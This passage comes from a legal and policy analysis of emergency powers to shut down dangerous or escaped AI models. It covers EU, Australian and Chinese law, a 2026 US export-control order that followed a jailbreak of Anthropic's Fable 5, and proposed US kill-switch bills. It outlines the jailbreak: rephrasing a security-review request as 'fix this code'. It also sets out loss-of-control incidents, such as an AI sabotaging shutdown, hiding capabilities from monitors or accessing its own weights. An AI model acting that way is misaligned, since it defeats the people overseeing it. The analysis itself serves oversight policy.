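The Act does not specify how long these steps should take. An evaluation must come before a request to reduce a systemic risk, but the Act does not expressly require one before a restriction or recall. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. In urgent cases the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards, so in theory it could restrict a model within days. Weeks or months seem more likely, because the procedure relies on documents, testing and talks with the developer, and a rushed decision would be easier to challenge in the EU's courts.

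Articles 92 and 93 do not let the Commission give orders to a data-centre operator, so even a very fast decision would not help much in the data-centre case. The Act also excludes research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover a system that escapes from a developer's internal tests.

National authorities also have some powers under the AI Act, but these cover AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. If an authority finds that a system poses a risk and breaks the rules, it can order the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system by a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company does not act, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. These powers work for a medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice but are poorly suited to a system that nobody is selling.

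The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, known as NIS2, is more promising for the data-centre case. It directly covers larger data-centre and cloud companies, and Article 32 lets national authorities give the most important of them binding instructions on the measures needed to prevent or remedy an incident, with a deadline. Authorities must normally give the company time to comment first, unless this would hinder an immediate response. It is uncertain whether "measures" could include switching off a whole building, and the answer depends partly on how each country has written the directive into its own law. Member states also keep their own emergency laws, because the EU treaties leave national security to them.

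Neither the AI Act nor NIS2 contains a scheme to compensate customers for a shutdown.

### Australia

Part 3A of Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, added in 2021 to deal with cyber emergencies, lets the Minister for Home Affairs authorise three kinds of intervention when an incident affects critical infrastructure. The minister can do this only if there is a material risk of serious harm to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security, and no other regulatory system could provide a practical and effective response.

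1. An information direction makes a company hand over information about the incident.
2. An action direction makes it do something, or stop doing something, such as disconnecting a server. The minister must be satisfied that the company is unwilling or unable to deal with the incident itself, and that the direction is reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible.
3. An intervention request brings in the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Its staff can access the company's computers, install programs, change or delete data and disconnect machines or take them away.

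The third step, intervention, is available only for cyber incidents, only if an action direction would not be a practical and effective response, and only if the prime minister and the defence minister both agree. The Home Affairs minister must consult the company before an action direction or an intervention, unless the delay would frustrate the response. An authorisation lasts at most 20 days. Neither an action direction nor an intervention may involve offensive cyber action against whoever is responsible for the incident. This could prevent the Directorate from using Part 3A to attack copies of an AI system on a hostile group's own servers.

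Most outside checks come after the government has acted. The government must report to a parliamentary committee on intelligence and security, and an independent inspector-general oversees the Directorate. Companies cannot challenge these decisions under Australia's ordinary judicial review statute, but they can still go to court under the Constitution.

The Act covers only some data centres. A data centre counts as critical infrastructure if its owner knowingly uses it wholly or primarily to serve governments, or to handle important data for the operators of other critical infrastructure. A hospital with a general intensive care unit is critical infrastructure, so the hospital in the data-centre case might bring the building under the Act, but only if handling its data were the building's main use. The operator could reasonably argue that it was not, because 1,000 small businesses use the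 same building. The minister can also declare additional assets critical, and it would make sense to do this for large shared data centres before an incident happens.

A company that complies with a direction in good faith is not liable for damages, and neither are Directorate staff who act in good faith. The tenants therefore could not recover their losses from the operator, as under the US Defense Production Act.

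The Act does provide for reasonable compensation if its operation results in an "acquisition of property". This repeats a guarantee in the Australian Constitution, which the courts read narrowly. In 2012, tobacco companies argued that a law requiring plain packaging had acquired their trademarks. The High Court rejected the claim because nobody had gained any property from the law, even though the companies had lost most of the use of their branding. Tenants whose servers went offline for two days would face the same problem.

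### China

China's Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, covers sudden events that cause or may cause serious harm to society and need an emergency response. Its four categories are natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and "social security" incidents, meaning threats to public order. The law does not list AI as a separate category.

China's overall national emergency plan, issued in February 2025 by the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council (the country's cabinet), places AI safety alongside dangers such as cyberattacks and epidemics. The plan divides responsibilities between authorities, but the power to give orders to a company comes from the Emergency Response Law and related statutes.

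Local governments at county level and above can use these powers, and higher levels take over as an emergency grows. After an accident, they can ban the use of equipment, close premises and stop business activities that might make the harm worse. In a social security incident, they can control buildings, equipment and the electricity supply in a given area. Either set of powers would cover an order to cut power to a data centre. The Cybersecurity Law also allows officials to cut network connections across a region during a major social security incident, with the State Council's approval.

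Chinese law requires officials to match their measures to the danger and, where they have a choice, to pick the measure that does less damage to people's rights. This resembles the British proportionality test but differs in who enforces it. Chinese governments must report on their emergency measures to the standing committee of the people's congress at their own level. However, the courts and congresses are not independent of the Communist Party, and a company would take a considerable risk by fighting an order during an emergency.

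As written, the rule on requisitioned property is more generous than Britain's. Authorities may requisition equipment, facilities and premises, but must return them promptly after use. They must pay "fair and reasonable" compensation for the requisition and for anything lost or damaged. An owner who disagrees with the amount can sue.

The operator would have a good claim to compensation if the authorities took over the data centre and used its machines to hunt for the escaped system, but an order to switch off would not be a requisition. The tenants might still receive help, because governments in affected areas must draw up plans for relief and compensation after an emergency. The law does not set the amounts or give each business a right to a particular sum.

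### The powers compared

The laws that do provide compensation usually do so only when the state takes or uses someone's property. This gives governments a financial reason to order a shutdown rather than take over the building, even though the tenants lose the same amount either way.

| Law | Trigger | Decision-maker | Strongest measure | Review | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | Threat of serious damage to welfare, the environment or security; urgent need for new provision | Monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | Almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including destroying property | Both Houses within seven days of receiving the regulations; courts | Left to whoever makes the regulations |
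| UK: clause NC12 (MPs did not vote on it) | AI-related compromise that poses a catastrophic risk | Secretary of State | Shutdown of a data centre or AI system | Report to Parliament within seven days; High Court after enforcement action | High Court could award it to operators or providers after enforcement action |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 | Breach of the Act, or systemic risk from a general-purpose model | European Commission | Withdrawal or recall of the model | EU courts | None |
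| Australia: Part 3A | Incident affecting critical infrastructure, with a risk of serious national harm | Minister for Home Affairs; the prime minister and defence minister must agree to intervention | The Signals Directorate takes action on a company's computers | Parliamentary committee, inspector-general, limited court review | Only for an acquisition of property |
| China: Emergency Response Law | Sudden event that may cause serious harm to society | Governments from county level up to the State Council | Closing premises, controlling electricity, requisition | People's congress committees; courts in requisition disputes | Fair and reasonable payment for requisitioned property |

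## What happened when the US government improvised in June 2026?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to block foreigners from using two of its models. Officials feared that people could get one of the models to help with cyberattacks, though no system had escaped. Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans quickly enough, so it withdrew the models from everybody for almost three weeks. The department was improvising, because Congress wrote export law to keep goods and know-how from reaching the wrong foreigners and had never passed a law for shutting down an AI service.

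### Three days from release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had more safeguards than Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5's extra safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that appear to involve help with hacking. A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order under which developers could volunteer their most capable models for government testing before release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), American and British government testers had helped it look for weaknesses in Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

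Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Violations could bring civil and criminal penalties. The requirement applied until further notice, and Lutnick did not explain why it was necessary.

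The order took effect immediately and covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic, unless they were permanent residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all users that evening. Its older models stayed available.

Access returned in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Fable 5 stayed offline. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide the next day.

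Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) lists the conditions of the settlement, based on a letter that Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Anthropic also trained a new classifier. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it claims that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but admits that it also blocks more harmless programming requests, so the product customers got back was slightly more restrictive than before.

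### The export-control letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology that could threaten national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually does this by publishing a rule that names the technology and the destinations for which exporters need a licence. BIS can act faster by confidentially notifying a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately. BIS had previously used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

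Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter to Anthropic. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

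Section 744.22 fits the order badly, because it covers a limited set of countries, while the order applied equally to a Canadian programmer and a Chinese intelligence officer. Mayer Brown, a law firm, calls a worldwide licence requirement based on this section unprecedented, though it accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives the government's fear some factual basis.

Four House members, including Ted Lieu, who later proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that they said section 4817, the interim-controls section, requires. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that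 the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). But he was describing how BIS handles "is informed" letters in general, so his testimony does not settle whether section 4817 requires more.

The department also needed the deemed-export rule to reach foreigners inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. For example, showing a controlled chip design to an Indian engineer in California counts as an export to India. The dispute is over whether Anthropic "releases" any technology when Fable 5 answers a question.

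### Is using a hosted model an export?

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the legal basis was plausible on its face, but only for some of what the government seemed to want. The paper distinguishes between control of a model's weights, its dangerous answers and all access to it.

The weights are the easiest case, since they are the technology itself, but people who use a hosted model never receive them. So a control on the weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, and might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

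Dangerous answers might also count as technology, which the regulations define as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberattack could meet that definition. The Harvard Law Review essay on the order objects that Lutnick restricted the models by name, without specifying any category of answer or any controlled item that the answers would help someone build. Until the model writes an answer, a user has at most potential access to technology, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release.

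A ban on all access is the hardest to defend. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. A Fable 5 user sends questions and receives answers, but never sees the weights or the code. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS lacked that power.

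The department's best reply is probably distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers to copy some of its abilities. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing a model's answers to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code even though skilled engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it, so the essay argues that the possibility of distillation should not make a model's answers a controlled release either. The comparison is persuasive as a reading of the present rules, but BIS could write a new rule if it thinks distillation is a greater danger.

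The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have used an exception for widely disseminated software. That defence seems weaker, because Anthropic would have had to argue both that the public already had the software and that users never receive it.

On balance, the order had a strong legal basis as applied to foreign employees who handled the weights, but a weak one as applied to ordinary customers. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign access could be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop dangerous answers, so the legal question depends partly on a disputed fact.

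### Two accounts of the danger

Lutnick's letter did not set out the government's case. The fullest version comes from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, whose account Rozenshtein summarises. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Sacks says it issued the export order as a last resort after Anthropic refused. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* also mentions reports of an earlier worry that groups connected to China had gained access to Mythos. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done it, he referred to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),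 the Commerce Department's testing body for AI.

Anthropic's account is very different. In its 12 June statement it said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which involved asking Fable 5 to read a codebase and fix its flaws. According to Anthropic, the flaws in the demonstration were few, minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic also disputes that it refused to help. According to an essay from the think tank CEPA, the company says officials gave it a 90-minute ultimatum without technical details and never genuinely asked it to cooperate.

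By the end of June, Anthropic had tested other models on the same material. It says Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws in Amazon's report. The company also disclosed that Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, which its first statement had left out. Writing such code is more serious than finding a flaw, but Anthropic says all eight other models it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much less capable model. If so, taking Fable 5 offline deprived attackers of very little.

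Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity expert, read the research paper behind the dispute. As CEPA describes the experiment, the researchers took open-source programs with known flaws, added code with planted flaws, and asked Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when asked to "fix this code" instead. Moussouris saw this as ordinary defensive work and concluded that the export controls harmed American cybersecurity. Her opinion is valuable because she works for neither side, but Anthropic chose her and gave her the paper, and she could not review any secret intelligence the government might have.

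Anthropic adds that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This claim would be more convincing if CAISI had published its findings. Krikorian says in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the administration told CAISI to stop publishing while officials carried out the order. The government does not seem to have released a technical finding of its own. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic's view that the jailbreak was minor, but nearly all of it comes from Anthropic or was relayed by it.

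Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that a federal judge in California later found the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism. An appeals panel in Washington nevertheless let the Pentagon exclude the company's models, and Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. Those cases concern a different department and a different decision, so they don't establish Lutnick's motive. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, which is some evidence against a vendetta and suggests a wider worry about hacking ability. However, only Anthropic received an order with penalties attached.

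### Who lost access?

The order most directly affected Anthropic's foreign employees. For two weeks, they could not lawfully use models that some of them had presumably helped build.

Security teams lost tools they were using for defence. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was testing the models. More than 80 security leaders signed a letter calling the shutdown reckless. Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reports that Mozilla had fixed 271 bugs in a single release with the help of Mythos Preview, an earlier model. But he also reports that by late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, which had patched only 97. Defenders were evidently short of people to repair flaws, so a pause of less than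 three weeks in finding new ones may have done less damage than the letter's signatories feared.

The largest group was paying customers. Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them could switch to Claude Opus 4.8 at once, and nobody had had access to Fable 5 for more than about three days, so the average loss was probably small. Businesses had more work to do. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised them to find every program that sent requests to the two models, including software set to adopt the newest model automatically, and to check their contracts and data rules before switching to a substitute.

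These were response losses, because the jailbreak had not harmed the customers. American customers are a slightly harder case because the order did not forbid Anthropic to serve them, so a government lawyer could say that Anthropic chose to cut them off. That would be a weak defence, since the department gave the company no time to build a nationality check and threatened it with criminal penalties if even one foreigner gained access.

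### Legion LegalTech's lawsuit

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the United States in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, with Lutnick among the defendants. Legion is an American company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada.

Legion said in its complaint that it had a "contractual right and license to access and use" Fable 5, as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Its contract was with Anthropic, which it did not sue, so it used the contract to show that the government's order had taken something from it. Legion argued that officials had exceeded their powers under the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies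 make decisions.

Legion described its harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential". It said that it had suddenly lost the main tool of its development work, that its engineers were idle, and that a small firm could not recover the ground it lost to competitors during the suspension. Some scepticism is reasonable, because Legion could have used Fable 5 for three days at most before access ended. Its lawyers also had a reason to use strong words, since a plaintiff must show irreparable harm to win a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks a government measure while the case continues. Legion may still have been under real pressure, because its foreign programmers had lost a tool that rivals also wanted back. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* gives no figure for the losses.

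Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. Press reports mention no claim for money, which is unsurprising because the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside unlawful decisions but does not provide damages. Whether the Constitution would require payment for lost access to a service is a separate question. Even if Legion had won completely, it would not have been compensated for the days it had already lost, and it would still have needed Anthropic to switch the model back on.

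The court never ruled on any of this, because Legion voluntarily dropped its claims within days of the order's withdrawal. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported this on 7 July. That leaves open whether an agency can shut off commercial AI without warning, evidence or process, which one of Legion's lawyers later said the case had been about (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

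### How well did the order work?

The order took both models offline within hours of Lutnick's letter. Under the EU's AI Act, by comparison, a developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts. Lifting the order took much longer than imposing it, partly because it had no expiry date and no published conditions for lifting it. Six days after the order began, the House members asked Lutnick what those conditions were. In Australia, by contrast, an authorisation to intervene in a company's systems lapses after 20 days at most.

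The order did not match the danger well. If the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks said, an American criminal could have used it too, and the order would not have stopped him. A foreign spy with a false American identity might also have kept his access. Anthropic closed both gaps by withdrawing the models from everyone, but only because it had no nationality check. Requiring Anthropic to fix the flaw within a few days or shut the models down would have addressed the alleged danger more directly. Sacks claims that officials did ask for a fix first, but if Anthropic's account of a 90-minute ultimatum is right, they probably did not leave enough time for one.

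Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, offers the best defence of the government, which is that officials who suspect dangerous knowledge is leaving the country should stop it first and argue about the technical merits afterwards. The argument has force because an attacker who has learned how to break into a system cannot be made to forget it. But the defence relies on somebody examining the merits soon after the shutdown. Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence in June with the government and partners such as Amazon. Moussouris also gave an outside opinion, but she had no power to lift the order.

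No independent body with that power ruled on the decision. BIS did not consult other departments as it does for licence applications, Congress could only ask questions, and the lawsuit ended without a judgment. Because no court has rejected the legal theory, BIS can use it again. Kessler told Congress that companies now know that if they stay out of the voluntary testing scheme, BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". To avoid another letter, a developer might well agree to testing that the law does not require. Mayer Brown notes that BIS could place dangerous models in a temporary public category of controlled technology, with technical thresholds that apply to every developer, which would be a fairer version of the same tool.

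The government's success in taking the models offline is weak evidence that it could stop a system that has escaped. Anthropic and its cloud partners held the weights, and the company obeyed within hours. In the data-centre case, the escaped copy is on machines that its developer cannot reach. The government could use a licence requirement to forbid the operator to send the copy abroad, but could not easily use one to make the operator cut the power, because switching off a machine is unrelated to exporting what is on it. The losses would also differ, because Fable 5's users had another Anthropic model available the same evening, while the 1,000 businesses and the hospital would lose the computers that run their own systems.

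## What would the proposed US shutdown laws allow?

Members of Congress, the governor of California and Anthropic have all proposed powers to stop a dangerous AI model. None had become law by early December 2026. The proposals differ on how serious the danger must be and whether an official or a judge should decide, but nearly all would apply to the company that develops or sells the model. Officials would therefore have no clear power over the building's operator in the data-centre case.

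### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict its model or shut it down. The company would have to carry out the order itself. The department would not get direct access to anyone's servers, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident.

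The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system or a product containing one, offers the technology to other people, and earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. A software company whose product is built on somebody else's model is covered if it meets these conditions. The bill excludes anyone who runs or offers a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

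The bill's revenue test may exempt new models. It counts revenue from "such technology", which a developer could argue means the particular model. A model released in June would have earned nothing the year before, so it would be exempt when people know least about its faults. Officials would reply that the phrase covers all the company's large models together. That reading makes more sense, because the bill would otherwise hardly ever apply to new models, but the wording is ambiguous. The Secretary could clarify it by regulation, since the bill requires the department to update its definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

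Before giving an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

1. Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
2. Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage.
3. Concealment, by the system, of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
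4. A loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or getting at its own weights without permission.

Unintended conduct is the only kind of incident that would have to cause a minimum amount of harm before officials could act. They could therefore act as soon as a system escaped, without waiting for casualties. They could also act over a minor incident, such as a model hiding one shortcut from a monitoring program, which arguably meets the test for concealment. The main safeguard is that any order they issue must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

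However, the incident must already have happened, so the Secretary could not act on a warning alone. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that the sponsors also want the bill to address models like Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The jailbreak that led to the June export order probably would not have allowed the Secretary to act, because the model had not pursued a goal of its own.

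The Secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and can then order the company to stop inference, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts or shut the system down. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, confirm that it has complied, and tell users about the order as far as practicable. Officials must then verify the shutdown through an audit, an inspection or technical records. This check could be valuable because OpenAI's own first sweep in July missed one version of the model.

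The order has no expiry date, and the Secretary does not have to set conditions for lifting it. The company can petition the Secretary within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the petition fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the order.

A company that defies an order faces a fine of up to $20 million a day, after a hearing. At the maximum rate, a company that only just met the revenue test would owe a year's revenue from the technology in 25 days. The maximum for other violations is $2 million a day.

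The reporting rule is too slow for an emergency. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI's staff linked their agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 4 August, ten days after the company stopped all use of the main model. The Secretary could act without a report, but would have to learn about the incident another way.

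### The FRONTIER Act

On the same day, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced a broader House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, about safety plans, audits and incident reports. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a "frontier model", meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The power would cover development and internal use as well as models on sale, whatever the developer's revenue.

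The trigger is an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk must also come from one of three sources: help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available; a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Officials could act before any harm occurs, but the threatened harm must be far greater than the Kill Switch Act requires.

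The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based only on a preliminary determination. Normally the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing the order. The Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too close, but must give written reasons. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

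A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary cannot issue another one on the same facts. A final order requires a written finding, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only with a new finding. Every order must include conditions for lifting it. These rules would have helped Anthropic in June, since Lutnick's order had no such limits.

The courts would have a much smaller role. They could not review a provisional order before the Secretary issued a final one, except on a claim that the section or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without a final one, no court would decide whether the evidence had justified it. A company could therefore lose its model for up to 45 days on one official's preliminary determination. The federal district court in Washington would review final orders and could set them aside if they were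 arbitrary or unlawful.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office calls section 8 of the FRONTIER Act the exclusive means for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But a commerce secretary could avoid the rule by claiming a smaller danger and using export-control law again. Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the June order, so it is hard to know whether the act would have prevented it.

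Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully defies an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's outline

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill among members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a trigger much like the FRONTIER Act's: a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The important difference is that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to stop the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

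Asking a judge first need not take long, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. Providing enough evidence is harder. In the Fable 5 dispute, the department would have had to show that a jailbreak created a near-term risk of enormous harm, while Anthropic argued that other public models could do the same things. On the evidence now public, the department would probably have lost, so the draft would have protected Fable 5's customers from the June shutdown. But it might also stop officials from acting on a real danger that they only partly understand.

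Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a more demanding outline for legislation on 30 November. According to Common Dreams, he proposed requiring companies to assess risks before they train advanced models or use them internally, requiring independent tests, and letting the government block unsafe models. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. These checks could prevent an emergency, but they would not help anyone stop a copy of a model that had already escaped.

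The outline is hard to reconcile with the company's draft. Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at the legal research group LawAI, objected that the draft did none of the sensible things in Amodei's essay. His objection is fair on blocking models, which the draft allows only when a catastrophe is close. The draft would also override some state rules, while Amodei wrote that he wants states to be largely free to adopt stronger protections. Anthropic's draft may therefore no longer be a reliable guide to what the company would support.

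### The Senate talks and the SAFE AI Act

Three senators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, discussed a bill of their own in September. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) adds that the Commerce Secretary might be able to demand proof of reasonable precautions and send in auditors.

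The negotiators had not published a text or agreed on how much power the government should have. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September. A power over releases would in any case be a poor emergency tool, because a dangerous model may already be on sale or may escape during testing.

House members Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of a bill called the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Read literally, that phrase could cover dangers far below the FRONTIER Act's billion-dollar threshold. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the legal text, so the final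 trigger may be narrower.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have instead proposed a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI and a pause in advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. A ban could make emergencies rarer, but officials would still need the power to deal with any that happened.

### California

California may act before Congress does. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released the recommendations of a state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state could also limit the use of AI to develop more powerful AI.

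Requiring developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their models would revive an idea that California had dropped. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, included this requirement. A 2025 California State Assembly analysis noted that the bill's successor, SB 53, required only disclosure on this point.

A California shutdown order could affect people far beyond the state, because OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered there and can stop their services for customers everywhere. The companies might argue in court that one state should not make this decision for the whole country.

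The FRONTIER Act's July text would weaken California's plan by stopping states from imposing new duties on developers about risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Shutdown orders are not on that list, and the rule that makes section 8 the exclusive route applies only to federal officials. California might therefore keep the power to stop a model but lose some of the information it would need to use that power well.

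### The chances in Congress

The Kill Switch Act was still before the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it. He would then be in a better position, because House Democrats will be in the majority and have elected him to their fourth-highest post.

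The FRONTIER Act is with the Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could reach the House floor in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But by 1 December, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal rules.

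The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. They could pass an AI bill through the House, but their majorities are too small to override a veto. In September, President Trump said that existing powers were adequate, and Reuters took this to suggest that he would not sign new rules. Any shutdown law before 2029 will probably need either his support or many Republican votes.

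### The three most detailed proposals

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
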